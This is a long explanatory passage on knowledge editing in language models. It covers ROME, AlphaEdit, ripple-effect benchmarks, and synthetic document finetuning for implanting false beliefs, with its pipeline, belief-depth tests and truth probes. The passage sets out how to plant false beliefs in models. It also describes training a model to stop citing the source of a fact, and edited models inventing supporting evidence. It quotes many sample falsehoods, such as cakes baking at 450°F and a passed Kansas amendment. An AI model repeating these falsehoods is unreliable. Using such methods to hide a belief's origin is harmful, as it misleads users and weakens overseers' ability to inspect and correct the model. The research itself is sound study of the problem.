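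In other tests the edit spread too far. Thibodeau edited GPT-2 so that cheese came from cow dung instead of milk. The French word "fromage" was unaffected, but "milk" became less likely for all the kinds of cheese he tried, including feta and gouda. Editing "cheddar" affected the other words more than editing "cheese" did, although an edit that followed the words' meanings would do the reverse. He warned that these results varied with the prompt. He also cited a hackathon project that had edited a model to place the Louvre in Rome. Given a remark about the Louvre and then the words "Barack Obama is from", the edited model answered "Rome".

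A person who learned that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would stop listing it among the sights of Paris, but the edited GPT-2 generates text that places it in either city, depending on the prompt. ROME has changed how the model continues texts that contain the tower's name. If a belief has to show in consistent behavior, ROME has not changed the model's belief about where the tower is.

### Questions that follow from an edit

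Two benchmarks from 2023 expanded such tests. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, which contains 2,000 recent real facts and 2,000 invented ones, half of them about well-known subjects. It has roughly 19 to 27 test questions per edit, generated by applying hand-written rules to the Wikidata database. Cohen and colleagues scored a model only on edits that had worked, and only on questions where it could already supply the other facts that the answer required.

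One of their examples gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The scores below are for ROME on GPT-2 XL.

| What the question tests | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | 27% |
| A further fact about the new answer | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 38% |
| A description in place of the subject's name | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | 38% |
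| Other facts about the subject, which should stay the same | Who is Prince's mother? | 38% |

The last score is the most surprising, because ROME had looked precise on CounterFact. But CounterFact checks whether an edit changes facts about other subjects, while these questions are about the edited subject. The model forms its key at the end of the name "Prince", before it has read whether the question is about a sibling or a mother. The new value therefore enters every answer about Prince, and the search for v\* penalizes only changes to what kind of thing he is.

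Edited models were at least 87 percent accurate in every setting when the subject went by another name, such as "Prince Roger Nelson". Logical consequences were hardest for famous subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy on them was 54 percent for randomly chosen subjects and under 6 percent for popular ones, perhaps because a model knows many more facts that depend on popular subjects.

When an edit failed to carry over to a related question, the model usually gave something other than its original answer. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA, a model with seven billion weights. The model gave its original answer in about a fifth of them, declined to answer in 45 percent, with words such as "unknown", and gave a wrong answer or unrelated text in the rest. Writing "Imagine that" and the new fact in the prompt scored 29 points higher than ROME on LLaMA.

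Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, used longer chains of facts. In one example, one edit makes James Watt the creator of the film character WALL-E, and another moves the headquarters of his employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The model should then answer "Beijing" when asked which city the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered in. Zhong and colleagues used only chains in which GPT-J knew every original fact. They asked each question in three wordings and counted it as correct if at least one of the three answers was right.

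Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5 percent of these questions correctly. After ROME had edited the facts for each question, the model gave the new answer to only 7.4 percent, although it could state each individual fact correctly for 85 percent of the chains. Prompting it to reason in written steps raised the score to 19.9 percent. This is probably because ROME chooses v\* to make the model output "James Watt", and nothing in the method makes that value useful for looking up where James Watt worked. Once the model has written the name, it can form the ordinary key from the text.

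*DeepEdit* (2024) found a fault in the benchmark. When a system applied all the edits together, edits made for some questions changed the right answers to others, affecting 998 of the 3,000 questions in the standard selection. Zhong and colleagues replaced the selection in September 2024. The scores above avoid the problem because they come from editing the facts for one question at a time. Logical consequences remain difficult. *ChainEdit* (2025), which presents a method built to produce them, still calls them the most challenging category.

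### From ROME to AlphaEdit

ROME edits one fact at a time. Its first successor, MEMIT, handles thousands together by spreading the change over several layers and solving for all the new pairs at once. If K₁ holds the keys for the new facts, V₁ their new values and K₀ the keys of facts to preserve, MEMIT's change to a layer is

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(K₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

This is a compromise between fitting the new facts and keeping the old ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) avoids it by multiplying every change by a matrix P, which removes any part of the change that would act on the preserved keys, so that ΔPK₀ = 0. The layer's output for every fact on the preserved list therefore stays exactly the same, however large the edit.

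In the two-number example, if (1,1) is on that list, AlphaEdit makes the same swap as before, ignoring its small penalty on large changes. Adding (0,1) as well would leave it no possible edit. Real layers face the same limit. Fang and colleagues take their preserved keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, far more than a layer has dimensions, so they treat directions that these keys hardly use as free to change. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and it covers only facts that resemble the sample.

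AlphaEdit still performs much better than MEMIT. After 2,000 successive edits to the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3, the new answer was more probable than the original in 99 percent of cases with AlphaEdit and 66 percent with MEMIT. For neighbouring subjects, the original answer was more probable in 68 percent of cases with AlphaEdit and 52 percent with MEMIT, compared with 89 percent before any editing. AlphaEdit therefore changed many answers it should have preserved, despite its proof of preservation.

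Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same scores on the original models and then tried newer ones. AlphaEdit worked on the small Qwen2.5, where the new answer won 99.8 percent of the time. On Phi-3 and Gemma-2 it won less than half the time. Gemma-2 rescales each MLP's output before passing it on, which probably undoes a calculation that assumes the output passes through unchanged. (Performance also fell at around 5,000 edits.)

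Suresh and Hariharan's most worrying result was that the edited models often wrote incoherent text, even when their scores were excellent. The program that generated the text was partly to blame. Suresh and Hariharan replaced it, but the edited models still wrote badly, and they could not determine whether the editing was a cause. The standard scores compare the probabilities of two candidate answers, so a model can score well without being able to write a sensible paragraph about the fact. Software faults have misled researchers before. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli found that irregularities in ROME's code had caused single edits to wreck a whole model.

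Other recent editors insert whole passages. *FABLE* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that a model could recite an inserted biography and still fail on its details, so reciting a passage is evidently a poor sign that a model can use what it contains. On a 100-point measure of overlap with the right answer, an earlier editor called UnKE scored 93 when the question asked for the whole passage and 27 when it asked for a single fact. FABLE, which first trains the lower layers on questions about the separate facts, scored 98 on whole passages and 54 on single facts.

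The one-way edits that Thibodeau found may be partly due to the order in which ordinary language models process text. When such a model processes "the Eiffel Tower", it can't use the words that follow. A diffusion language model fills in hidden words anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) edited two such models by hiding different parts of one statement in turn, including its subject. Correct answers to reversed questions rose from 22 to 63 percent in one model and from 20 to 84 percent in the other, while published editing methods for ordinary models gained less than three points. But the method writes the reverse association into the weights as a second key-value pair, so the models did not infer it from the forward statement. The result therefore gives no reason to expect consequences that the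 edit did not write in.

### What a successful edit proves

Meng and colleagues hoped to learn how models store facts and how to change them. They wrote that inserting a fact that generalizes and stays specific "would demonstrate fine-grained understanding of the association-storage mechanisms". The argument is appealing because someone who can make a precise change to a mechanism presumably knows how it works.

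If causal tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing should work best at the layer where tracing shows the largest effect for that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* by tracing 652 facts in GPT-J and editing each one at several layers. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, which ROME and MEMIT edit, but ROME changed those facts anyway. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in how well an edit raised the probability of the new answer, and adding each fact's tracing result increased this to 94.8 percent. At ROME's usual layer, the correlation between the tracing result and editing success was slightly negative.

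ROME worked almost perfectly at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, which may have left little variation for tracing to explain. But they also tried four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, with several editing methods. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average. Much of the variation was left to explain, but tracing accounted for at most 3.2 more percentage points. The results were similar when they scored reworded prompts and neighbouring subjects.

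An edit can evidently override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. Suppose a secretary copies an address from a card file onto an envelope. If someone changes the address on the envelope from Paris to Rome, the letter will go to Rome, but the card file still lists Paris, and the next letter will go there. Similarly, ROME's success shows that editing a certain layer can change the model's answer. It is weak evidence that the layer stored the fact, and even weaker evidence that the edit replaced it.

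Meng and colleagues' own paper contains a partial reply. They conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact, in which case edits should succeed at several layers. They also found that edits generalized best, on average, at the middle layers and at the last token of the subject's name, where tracing effects were strongest on average. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing revealed something real about how information moves through the model, and that it helped to identify the right token to edit. In their view, finding where the model carries information about a fact, as tracing does, is a different question from finding where an edit will change the output.

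That justifies tracing as science, but it doesn't make a model's beliefs scrutable. With ROME, tracing was the best available way to locate a fact, yet it provided almost no information about where to edit it. Neither the tracing nor the edit showed that the model would still place the Eiffel Tower in Paris when asked about Paris.

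## Training on documents that treat a statement as true

A language model learns a well-known fact from many kinds of text. The Eiffel Tower's location comes up in guidebooks, news reports, novels and lists of things to see in Paris, so a model that predicts all of these well has to connect the tower with Paris from several starting points. ROME adds a single association, which may be why an edited model still places the tower in Paris when the question starts from Paris. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) instead imitates the variety of ordinary training by finetuning the model on thousands of documents written by another language model.

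*Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) described the method and tested it on a range of false statements, including that cakes bake at 450°F (about 230°C) rather than 350°F (about 180°C). Researchers mostly want such edits for safety testing, for example to see how a model behaves when it holds a false belief about its own situation.

Before SDF, people usually turned statements into training text by paraphrasing them. In 2023, Shankar Padmanabhan and colleagues used a form of distillation instead. They placed a statement in the prompt of one copy of a model, then trained a second copy to make the same predictions without the statement. In deductive closure training, which Afra Feyza Akyürek and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model writes out claims that a new statement implies or contradicts, judges which are true, and trains on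 those. Both methods are meant to put an edit's consequences into the weights along with the edit. SDF does the same with far more text, and its designers intended it for statements that contradict what the model already knows.

### From one line to 40,000 documents

For the cake edit, Wang and colleagues' procedure runs as follows.

1. The editor chooses the statement that cakes bake at 450°F.
2. The editor provides a universe context, a description several paragraphs long of a world in which professional bakers use that temperature.
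3. A language model condenses this description into key facts. For each key fact, it lists kinds of document that might mention it, such as textbooks and news articles.
4. The model turns each kind into specific ideas. One might be a chapter on ovens for culinary students.
5. The model writes several full documents for each idea.
6. The model criticises and rewrites each document, removing blanks such as "[Name here]" and any passage that gives the true temperature.
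7. The editor trains the target model on the finished documents as if they were more pretraining text.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) added to the last step by mixing in an equal number of ordinary web pages and putting a short tag at the start of every synthetic document. Their usual run used 40,000 synthetic documents and 40,000 web pages.

The universe context is the easiest part of the procedure's output to inspect, because it is short and in plain language. Slocum and colleagues use it to answer some questions that the statement leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would have a different length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square. The editor can therefore decide some of the consequences in writing instead of leaving them all to the model.

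It also teaches the model claims that are not in the statement. Slocum and colleagues' version of the cake edit includes the claims that professional bakers use frozen butter and add olive oil, vinegar, boiling water and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract to the batter. Anyone who read only the line about oven temperature would miss most of what the editor set out to teach.

As in pretraining, the training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted each document:

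loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | tag, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are the document's tokens, p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the sum runs over the whole document. If the model gives "450" a probability of 1 percent after "preheat the oven to", that token adds 4.6 to the loss. At 90 percent it adds only 0.1. The sum leaves out the tag's own tokens, so the model takes the tag into account without learning to write it. (Slocum and colleagues train a small add-on to the weights, a common way to save computing power, but the loss is the same.)

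The model only learns to predict text in which bakers take 450°F for granted. The editor hopes that it will then answer questions as if 450°F were correct, though no training step tells it to believe this.

### How the edit fares as the statement gets less plausible

Wang and colleagues tested twelve false facts in three classes of plausibility, mainly on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic.

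| Class of statement | What the model knew before | Example of a false statement |
|---|---|---|
| Events after its training data ends | Nothing about the event | A Jeju Air jet landed safely at Muan in December 2024 (it crashed) |
| Events before its training data ends | The true account | Twelve nations bid for the 2034 football World Cup (only Saudi Arabia did) |
| Egregious falsehoods | Basic facts that rule it out | Cakes bake at 450°F; gravity follows an inverse cube law |

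They tested the model with four kinds of question. The first kind was multiple-choice, about details of the false account, and the second presented the true and false versions side by side. The third was open-ended, and another language model judged which version the answer fitted. For the fourth and hardest kind, they gave the tested model the full universe contexts for both versions and asked it to reason about which was more likely to be true.

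In all three classes, training moved the models' answers to the first three kinds of question towards the false account. On the hardest kind, the edited models chose the false account less often as it became less plausible, and for the most egregious facts they often identified the true account. Wang and colleagues concluded that SDF can insert all but the most implausible beliefs.

The results for recent events look better than they are, partly because Wang and colleagues picked surprising real events, so even an unedited model sometimes rated the false version as more likely. The scores for open-ended questions about events also leave out the cases where a model declined to answer, which happened about 20 percent of the time with edited models and about half the time with unedited ones.

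After training on documents that treated an inverse cube law of gravity as true, Haiku used that law to solve a physics problem. When it saw the true and false descriptions of gravity together, it concluded that gravity does not follow that law. The model relied on the inserted belief in some situations and rejected it in others. The cake edit belongs to the same class.

More capable models did not seem less likely to believe such documents. Wang and colleagues found that belief in the egregious facts stayed roughly constant from Claude 3 Haiku up to the much stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Slocum and colleagues tested open models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, and the larger ones believed the false facts as much as the smaller ones or more. All of these models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so the trend may not hold for newer models.

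The training did little harm to Haiku's scores on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's scores fell a lot, probably because OpenAI's finetuning service forced Wang and colleagues to present each document as a chatbot's reply. These tests can miss subtler damage, such as a weaker ability to tell real things from invented ones.

### What makes the training work

Slocum and colleagues varied the documents to find out which properties matter. They mostly used Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights.

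#### Consistency

Wang and colleagues initially reported that the rewriting step made a drastic difference. Two months later they found that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had not been shown the universe context. Some drafts therefore contradicted the context, and rewriting had been correcting those contradictions. With the bug fixed, rewriting helped only modestly.

Slocum and colleagues started from poor documents and improved one property at a time. The model's belief rose most when the documents agreed with the universe context and stated its claims directly. Realism mattered much less, and it made no difference whether the people and institutions in the documents were famous, invented or absent. A person would probably give more weight to a named culinary institute than to an anonymous page, but these models apparently did not.

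#### Variety

In another experiment, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts had produced them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the universe context. More variety hardly changed the model's answers to direct questions, but it made the model much better at using the fact in other tasks. For the cake edit, a direct question would be how hot the oven should be. A task might be to write software for a smart oven, where the model has to choose a temperature although the prompt never mentions it. The same gap between direct questions and other tasks appeared in the FABLE experiments with inserted passages.

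#### Number and plausibility

Belief in a false fact usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. More plausible facts needed few documents beyond that, while belief in the egregious ones kept rising up to 40,000. For the plausible facts, repeating a small set of documents many times worked almost as well as using a larger set. For one egregious fact, about a comment that supposedly makes programmers skip the code below it, replacing 40,000 documents with 2,000 repeated ones lowered belief from 80 to 50 percent.

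An editor can partly predict how hard an edit will be. Slocum and colleagues asked the unedited model to rate each false fact's plausibility from 1 to 10, but these ratings were a weak predictor of success. The probability that the model gave to the false answers in multiple-choice questions was a much better predictor, accounting for about 60 percent of the variation in most measures of success. It does not predict what else the edit will change.

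#### The tag and the web text

Training a model only on documents about one subject, such as cakes, can make it bring up that subject when nobody has asked. Slocum and colleagues saw this after training a model on a false account of how US regulators reviewed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model cited treatments like Relyvrio. A model predicts such documents better if it treats their subject as likely from the first word, and this tendency carries over into conversation.

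Including ordinary web pages in the training data counteracts the habit of bringing up Relyvrio, because giving the word too much probability makes the model worse at predicting those pages. The tag helps more. It precedes every synthetic document and no web page, so the model can learn to bring up Relyvrio only after the tag. When editors then use the model without the tag, it mentions the fact much less often, though still somewhat more than an unedited model would.

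Without the tag, the model in Slocum and colleagues' tests largely kept the belief but mostly lost the habit of mentioning it. This wasn't obvious in advance, because the model could have learned that cakes bake at 450°F only in documents that follow the tag, and kept 350°F for everything else.

Some editors want an implanted fact to come up more readily, because a model may state it correctly when asked and then ignore it in a long task where it ought to matter. Researchers who ran into this problem have dropped the tag, and sometimes the web text too. They have also written documents closer to the task. For example, when a test has the model rewrite a program in TypeScript, a general document on how European regulators like programs to handle errors may not change the model's code, while a document on what those regulators require of TypeScript programs does.

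The same statement can therefore produce a model that rarely mentions the fact or one that mentions it at every opportunity.

### Training on documents labelled as false

Slocum and colleagues also began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A stronger version summarised the false account and pointed out which parts were untrue. When asked directly, the model easily recognised from these warnings that the documents were false.

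Training on documents with these warnings still implanted the beliefs. The warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. The model mostly learned that the claims were true, even though a person reading the same pages would have learned that they were false.

One instruction did prevent the edit. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that each began with an instruction to pretend that a set of false facts was true. When they removed the instruction after training, the model no longer showed the belief. They suggest that the training had changed how the model plays a part but not its ordinary answers. A similar instruction at the top of documents weakened the edits but did not prevent them all.

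This makes it harder to predict an edit's effects by reading the training text. A human reader would take both "this is false" and "pretend this is true" as signs not to believe what follows. The two phrases affected the model differently, and the difference depended partly on the format of the page. An editor could not have predicted this from the meaning of the sentences.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

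SDF needs a new training run for every edit. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to replace these runs with a single one that would make a model believe any statement inside a special "facts" tag in its prompt. They call this method prompt-conditioned SDF.

They began with a bank of 10,280 false facts written by a language model. For each fact they used, other models wrote a universe context and up to 500 documents. Each training example was the facts tag containing one statement, followed by a document that took the statement for granted. The loss covered only the document and not the tag, as in ordinary SDF. Over thousands of statements, the best way to predict the documents is to treat whatever is in the tag as true.

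When Sutradhar and Roger trained the model on such documents alone, it often went along with false facts even when the tag was missing. They therefore added ordinary requests paired with the original model's answers. Some of these requests had no tag or an empty one, and others had a tag containing a fact unrelated to the request. They also put true facts in some of the tags so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood.

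They then tested statements that the model had never trained on. Without this training, Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, treated them as true in 9 percent of its answers to simple questions. Training on 100 facts raised this to 65 percent, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86 percent. After the first hundred, each tenfold increase in the number of facts added about ten percentage points.

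Extra text probably isn't the main reason the larger runs did better, although each extra fact came with 100 extra documents. In a separate experiment with only 40 facts, raising the number of documents per fact from 100 to 500 barely helped.

#### Believing a fact and following a tag

A model can act on a statement because it believes it or because it takes the tag as an instruction. Sutradhar and Roger tried to distinguish these cases by checking whether the model mentioned its source. They did not count an answer as evidence of belief if it included words like "the provided facts state that", even if the words appeared only in the model's written reasoning.

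By this stricter count, belief reached about 54 percent with 100 training facts and 76 percent with 4,000. It was lower for false claims from two public collections. On one of them, RippleEdits, it rose from about 16 to about 60 percent. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90 percent of unseen facts, but it did so without citing the prompt in at most 20 percent of cases. If larger models are better at tracking where a statement came from, the method may get harder to use as models improve.

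Prompt-conditioned SDF came close to ordinary SDF for most kinds of fact on questions about a fact's consequences and on rough numerical estimates that depended on it. It did worse on practical tasks, where the model cited the prompt far more often, and on events after the model's training data ended. It also did worse when users objected. Sutradhar and Roger had a user question the model's answer and then claim to have checked authoritative sources that contradicted it. The model gave up its belief more often than one trained on thousands of documents about that single fact, though less often than one with only an ordinary prompt.

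#### Training against the measure

To stop the model citing its prompt, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training makes the better ones more likely. An answer received a point only if it treated the fact as true and did not cite the tag or the prompt as its source. Afterwards, the model matched ordinary SDF on some tests and resisted objections better.

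Sutradhar and Roger warn that this result may not show stronger belief, because they rewarded the model for the same behavior they used to measure belief, which was acting on a fact without mentioning its source. The model may only have learned not to mention the tag. They tested it on different questions from those used in training, which helps a little, and also looked for signs of disbelief in its activations.

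The reward also makes answers less scrutable. When an answer includes the phrase "according to the facts provided", a reader can trace the claim to a line in the prompt, as Kay's newspaper reader could trace a story to an entry in her profile. Prompt-conditioned SDF keeps the edit in a readable line that anyone can delete, but it counts as a success only when the answer no longer refers to that line.

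The answers can also add substantial claims of their own to the text in the tag. In one test, the tag contained an invented theorem from 1929, which held that central banks must raise interest rates during deflation. When asked for talking points for a podcast, an edited version of Llama 3.1 presented the theorem as established economics. The model added that the Bretton Woods Conference had reaffirmed the theorem in 1944, and that the US economy grew by 8.4 percent over two years after the Federal Reserve applied it in 1937. Deleting the line from the tag would remove the theorem from later prompts but would not correct the existing talking points, where the editor's one claim is hard to tell from the model's additions.

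### Who writes the edit

With SDF, a person writes the statement and can check the universe context, but a language model writes nearly everything the target model learns from. Slocum and colleagues' documents average about 500 tokens, so 40,000 of them contain about 20 million tokens, or roughly 15 million words, and cost about $80 to generate. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

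Those pages contain many claims that the editor never made. Slocum and colleagues also tried training on invented conversations. In one about the cake, a user planning a course for apprentice chefs asks for authoritative sources on oven temperatures. The reply calls 450°F scientifically validated and claims that it causes microscopic changes in starch and protein. It cites *Professional Baking* by Wayne Gisslen, a real textbook, so training text meant to change a temperature also misrepresents what a real author recommends.

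Machine-written documents also have stylistic habits. Slocum and colleagues' documents used words of surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, presumably because the false facts were surprising to the model that wrote them. When Slocum and colleagues asked edited models whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, the models often named the implanted fact. In another project, the name "Sarah Chen" appeared 439,000 times in the synthetic documents before anyone intervened.

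An editor can find common faults by reading a random sample of the documents. If one document in twenty has a certain fault, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include it. If only one in a thousand has it, a sample of that size has less than a 10 percent chance of including it, although a training set of 40,000 documents would contain 40 with the fault. Forty documents are probably too few to overturn something the model knows well, since the false facts needed thousands. They might be enough to affect a detail the model has no information about, but nobody appears to have tested this.

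Editors already use language models to check the rest. Sutradhar and Roger had one remove hedging and any allusion to the true fact from every document, then used a simple program to discard documents with telltale words. These checks make the text more consistent, which is what makes the training effective. How well they work as a safeguard depends on whether the model checks for the right things. Barnes raised the same difficulty about texts too long for people to read.

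Wang and colleagues also worry that if the practice becomes common, models may come to expect people to plant false beliefs in them and stop taking people at their word. That would make it harder to correct a model with a true statement. Wang and colleagues recommend caution in using SDF outside research. They advise developers who do use it on a widely used model to tell the model that its training included such documents, without necessarily revealing which beliefs are false.

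With prompt-conditioned SDF, people write even less of the text. Language models wrote the false statements as well as the documents, and another model judged whether the edited models believed the statements. Sutradhar and Roger checked a sample of its judgments. The person who later uses such a model writes one short line in a tag. The model is ready to believe that line because it was trained, in their main run, on nearly 500,000 documents about other things.

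## Testing whether the model believes the edited fact

When asked, a model trained on the cake documents will usually say to set the oven to 450°F. A baker who believed this would also expect ovens to wear out sooner, and would argue with a colleague who lowered the temperature. To measure how far an edited model behaves this way, Slocum and colleagues used belief depth, the degree to which an edited fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training. They tested whether the model uses the fact in other tasks, keeps it when challenged, and has activations for it that resemble those for true statements.

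They mostly worked with Llama 3.3 and 24 false facts, which they implanted one at a time.

| Class | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Honeybees defending their colony can fly at over 80 miles an hour |
| Subtle | 5 | Children dream only in black and white until the age of three or four |
| Events before the training data ends | 5 | In 2022, Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution (they voted not to) |
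| Events after the training data ends | 5 | The uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed in December 2024 (it succeeded) |

Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with an in-context edit and a direct weight edit. For the in-context edit, Claude wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each fact, and the researchers kept the most convincing one. For the direct weight edit, they split each universe context into single-sentence claims and then applied AlphaEdit. Another Claude model judged whether each answer fit the false account or the true one. The researchers excluded answers that did not clearly fit either, so a high score means that the edited model's answers rarely fit the true account, but the model may not have mentioned the edit every time.

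### Using the fact in other tasks

One of the subtle facts is an invented psychological theory, credited to a fictitious Dr Elena Marconi, that traders unconsciously prefer prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of question or task to test whether the model believed the theory, none of which mentioned it. They gave the model a practical task (repairing a trading program), asked about an implication (whether a finance degree should require neuroscience courses), and requested a Fermi estimate, a rough calculation from guessed quantities, of the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology with quantitative finance.

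On all three kinds of question, the prompted models and the SDF models generally answered in line with the implanted facts, though much less so for egregious facts in practical tasks. The SDF models gave the false answers as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, although every training document was in English. AlphaEdit mostly failed. Each edit needs a short subject and a short object close together, and a narrative doesn't divide into statements of that form. For example, "The amendment passed by 52 to 48 percent" is short enough but doesn't connect the amendment to Kansas or abortion, and adding that context makes the activations that AlphaEdit uses as the key less distinct. Entering many rewordings of every claim didn't help.

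The three published answers about tuition revenue suggest that prompting's score may be too high. The SDF model attributed the growth of these programmes partly to the invented research, assumed 14 programmes with 68 students each, and estimated $66 million a year. The AlphaEdit model did not mention the theory and estimated $23.4 million. The prompted model mentioned it as a reason for growing interest in the field and estimated $23 million. One answer from each model is weak evidence, but the judge considered the reasoning as well as the number, so a model could score higher by citing a fact that did not affect its calculation.

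### Keeping the belief under challenge

The mildest challenge was to warn the model in the prompt that it had just been "finetuned on something false" and ask it to answer from common sense and first principles. The SDF model still answered that the Kansas amendment had passed by 52 to 48 percent, while the prompted and AlphaEdit models answered that voters had defeated it. Across all 24 facts, the warning lowered belief only slightly in the SDF models but substantially in the prompted ones.

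Slocum and colleagues next showed each model an answer that contained the implanted fact, said it came from a different model with some false beliefs, and asked what was wrong with it. The prompted model immediately spotted the error about Kansas and added that 59 percent had voted against the amendment. The SDF model raised a minor objection about whether a court was still blocking a six-week abortion ban, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

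The result was different for egregious facts. As with Claude 3.5 Haiku earlier, a model trained on the inverse cube law of gravity used it in physics problems but rejected it under scrutiny, this time when asked to critique a text that stated it. The model relies on the cube law when a question takes the physics for granted and rejects it when a question raises the possibility of error, so neither answer is its real view. Asking for a critique is therefore an easy way to find an absurd belief, but it works badly for plausible ones, which a human reader is also more likely to miss.

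In the hardest conversation, a second model argued against the implanted fact over four turns. The SDF models mostly kept defending the fact and often tried to persuade their opponent with details from the universe context, while the prompted models often conceded. The published debate about Kansas is a weaker test than it sounds, though, because the opponent never gave the actual result of the vote, which a person who remembered it correctly would have done first. It objected instead that the margin was too narrow for such quick legal effects and that the campaign's message didn't fit the outcome.

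#### When the contradiction comes from a search

Slocum and colleagues made it look as though the model had searched the web and found the complete true account. The model's belief in the implanted fact fell substantially, much more than it did in response to arguments.

An unedited model given a search result with the false account largely adopted it, although it knew better. For most classes of fact, this shift was about as large as the edited model's shift back to the truth after it saw an accurate search result. These models defer to search results whatever they believed beforehand, so the edited model's shift doesn't show that it had known the truth all along. Any test of robustness needs this kind of comparison, because a model that drops an implanted belief under pressure may drop true ones just as easily.

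It also matters to anyone who relies on an edit, because a model that works alone and reads web pages will eventually come across the truth about Kansas.

#### More time to think

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model would find the contradictions by itself if it reasoned for longer. They implanted six of the facts in Qwen3-32B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They lengthened the reasoning in four ways, such as asking for up to 30 steps or telling the model to think for a simulated working day, and always encouraged it to question what it knew. No method consistently reduced belief in the implanted facts. The model switched between the implanted claim and the true one partway through in at most 10 percent of cases. When it did, it usually switched to the true claim on egregious facts and to the implanted claim on plausible ones. In one answer about cakes, it described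 350°F as common advice but still chose 450°F.

Slocum and colleagues stopped at about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, roughly two pages, because the model only repeated itself after that. Current models reason usefully for far longer. The researchers also suspect that reasoning training has so far given models little cause to doubt their firm beliefs, and they expect this could change.

#### Edited opinions

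Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, ran similar tests on claims about public figures' positions, such as that Kamala Harris supports higher taxes on the wealthy. A model normally supports such a claim with speeches and votes, so an edit has to overcome that evidence as well as the claim. The researchers collected 2,178 documented positions of 261 American public figures and tried to reverse them with eight methods, not including SDF.

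An answer scored 0 if it did not give the edited opinion, 1 if it gave the opinion with no proper evidence or with evidence against it, and 2 if it supported the opinion with evidence. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B. The FT-M method finetunes a single layer.

| Method | Asked directly (0–2) | Challenged once (0–2) | Multiple choice, letter only | Multiple choice, after reviewing the evidence |
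|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.99 | 0.91 | 95% | 33% |
| FT-M | 1.00 | 0.48 | 82% | 9% |
| ROME with evidence | 1.64 | 1.21 | 81% | 73% |
| FT-M with evidence | 1.90 | 0.67 | 86% | 71% |

In the challenge, a user pointed out that the person's real position was well documented and asked why the model was saying otherwise. Every answer that kept the edited opinion scored at least 1, so FT-M's average of 0.48 means the model dropped the edited opinion more than half the time. ROME held up much better against a single challenge, but the last two columns show its weakness. A model that had picked the edited opinion 95 percent of the time picked it and gave a supporting analysis only 33 percent of the time when it had to go through the evidence first. In one answer, an edited model stated that Harris supports an absolute right to own guns, called this "a bit misleading", and described a bill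 to ban assault weapons that it said she had co-written.

For the last two rows, Cao and colleagues asked the edited model for evidence, which it readily made up, and then edited the model again to give the opinion together with that evidence. The new edits were more persuasive but still didn't last. In a separate test with 200 conversations, the average score for ROME with evidence fell from 1.71 to 0.65 after one challenge and to zero after a second, when every one of those models no longer gave the edited opinion. A different model, Mistral, still averaged 0.57 after the second challenge. Some of this is probably sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with an insistent user, but Cao and colleagues did not test how often an unedited model gives up a true opinion under the same pressure.

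### How truth probes work

All these tests depend on what a model writes. A truth probe uses its activations instead. If h is the list of numbers that one layer produces at the last token of a statement, the probe calculates

P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that P is near 1 for statements known to be true and near 0 for false ones. The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along that direction a statement's activations lie.

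Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probe at layer 35 of Llama 3.3, using 200 statements that put things such as airlines and artists in the right or wrong category. They then applied it to pairs of answers about the edited fact. An edit succeeded if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the correct one as false. SDF edits usually succeeded, except for the most egregious facts.

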